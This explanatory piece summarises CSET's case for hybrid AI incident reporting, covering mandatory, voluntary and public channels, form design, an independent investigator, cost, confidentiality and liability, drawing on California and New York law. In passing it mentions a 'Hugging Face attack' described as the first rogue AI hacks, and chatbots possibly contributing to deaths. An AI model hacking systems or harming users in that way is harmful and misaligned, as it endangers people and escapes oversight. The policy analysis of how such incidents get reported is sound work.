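Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues for three ways of reporting in CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, a summary of a March 2024 paper by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase. Companies would have to report certain incidents, could volunteer others, and members of the public could report what they had seen. The same two researchers set out the strengths and weaknesses of each in another paper, Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection*:

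- Compulsory reports are consistent and can include the root cause, but the rules are slow to introduce and somebody has to enforce them.
- Voluntary reports are less of a burden, but companies may leave out whatever embarrasses them. In American health care, according to CSET, relying on them led to missing incidents and data that researchers couldn't compare.
- Reports from the public, which include journalists' and watchdogs' work, are the likeliest to catch a new kind of harm. They are also the messiest, seldom explain the cause, and tend to peak when a subject is new.

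California law already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, encourages them to report similar incidents with less powerful models, and lets the public submit reports through a portal. But all three channels use the same narrow definition of an incident, so having more channels did not help capture the Hugging Face attack. A system that combines these channels would need a broader definition for at least some of its reports.

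CSET also wants a standard classification, so that researchers could combine reports from different industries. Frase and Dixon use an example from banking to show the drawback of a strict form. American banks had to file a highly structured report on any transaction over $10,000, and criminals learned to move money without triggering one. The authorities later added a suspicious activity report, which has categories that they update and space for free text. This report is harder to analyse but much better at revealing new crimes. The example suggests that an AI incident form should have a few compulsory fields, such as the date, the system, the harm and the evidence that AI was involved, followed by room for a full account.

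CSET's other main proposal is an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents and recommend safety measures, as investigation boards do in transport. It could examine logs that newspapers and AIID editors never see, and settle questions that databases leave open, such as whether a chatbot contributed to a death. The New York law and California's reporting rules both require an office to review incident reports, but neither creates a separate investigator of this kind.

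Companies and researchers object to wider reporting for several reasons, including its cost, which can be heavy for a small firm. California and New York avoid most of this problem by covering only developers of very powerful models, and New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its scheme. This approach is reasonable for a narrow law, but if every hospital or landlord using AI had to report, the form would need to be much shorter.

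Broad rules can also produce many useless reports. Frase and Dixon would set different triggers for different events. A death would require a quick report with basic facts and a fuller analysis later, while a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs would require nothing. Police use of AI might need reporting even if the harm was slight. This would help, but regulators would still need enough staff to read the reports they require. American financial institutions, for example, now file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year.

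Confidentiality is a harder problem because a report may describe a weakness that hackers could exploit or contain a patient's private details. Frase and Dixon suggest giving regulators and auditors the full analysis and the public a summary. California and New York have chosen something like this, but their anonymous totals are too vague for outsiders to check. The states could publish the type of system, the type of harm and the month without naming the victim or explaining how to repeat an attack.

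Rao and colleagues also list fear of lawsuits among the reasons that companies avoid transparency, and one workshop participant pointed to a "lack of incentives to report incidents". Aviation offers a partial answer, because American law bars the transport safety board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. A similar rule for AI could protect what a company tells investigators while leaving the original chat logs available to a bereaved family's lawyers. If the rule protected the logs too, it would close off the route by which the public learned most of what it knows about chatbot deaths.

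The Hugging Face attack has strengthened the case for broader duties. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues say California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The governor's November recommendations include expanded incident reporting and a power to order dangerous models shut down. They are not yet law, and the announcement doesn't specify whether a single death linked to a chatbot would count as an incident.
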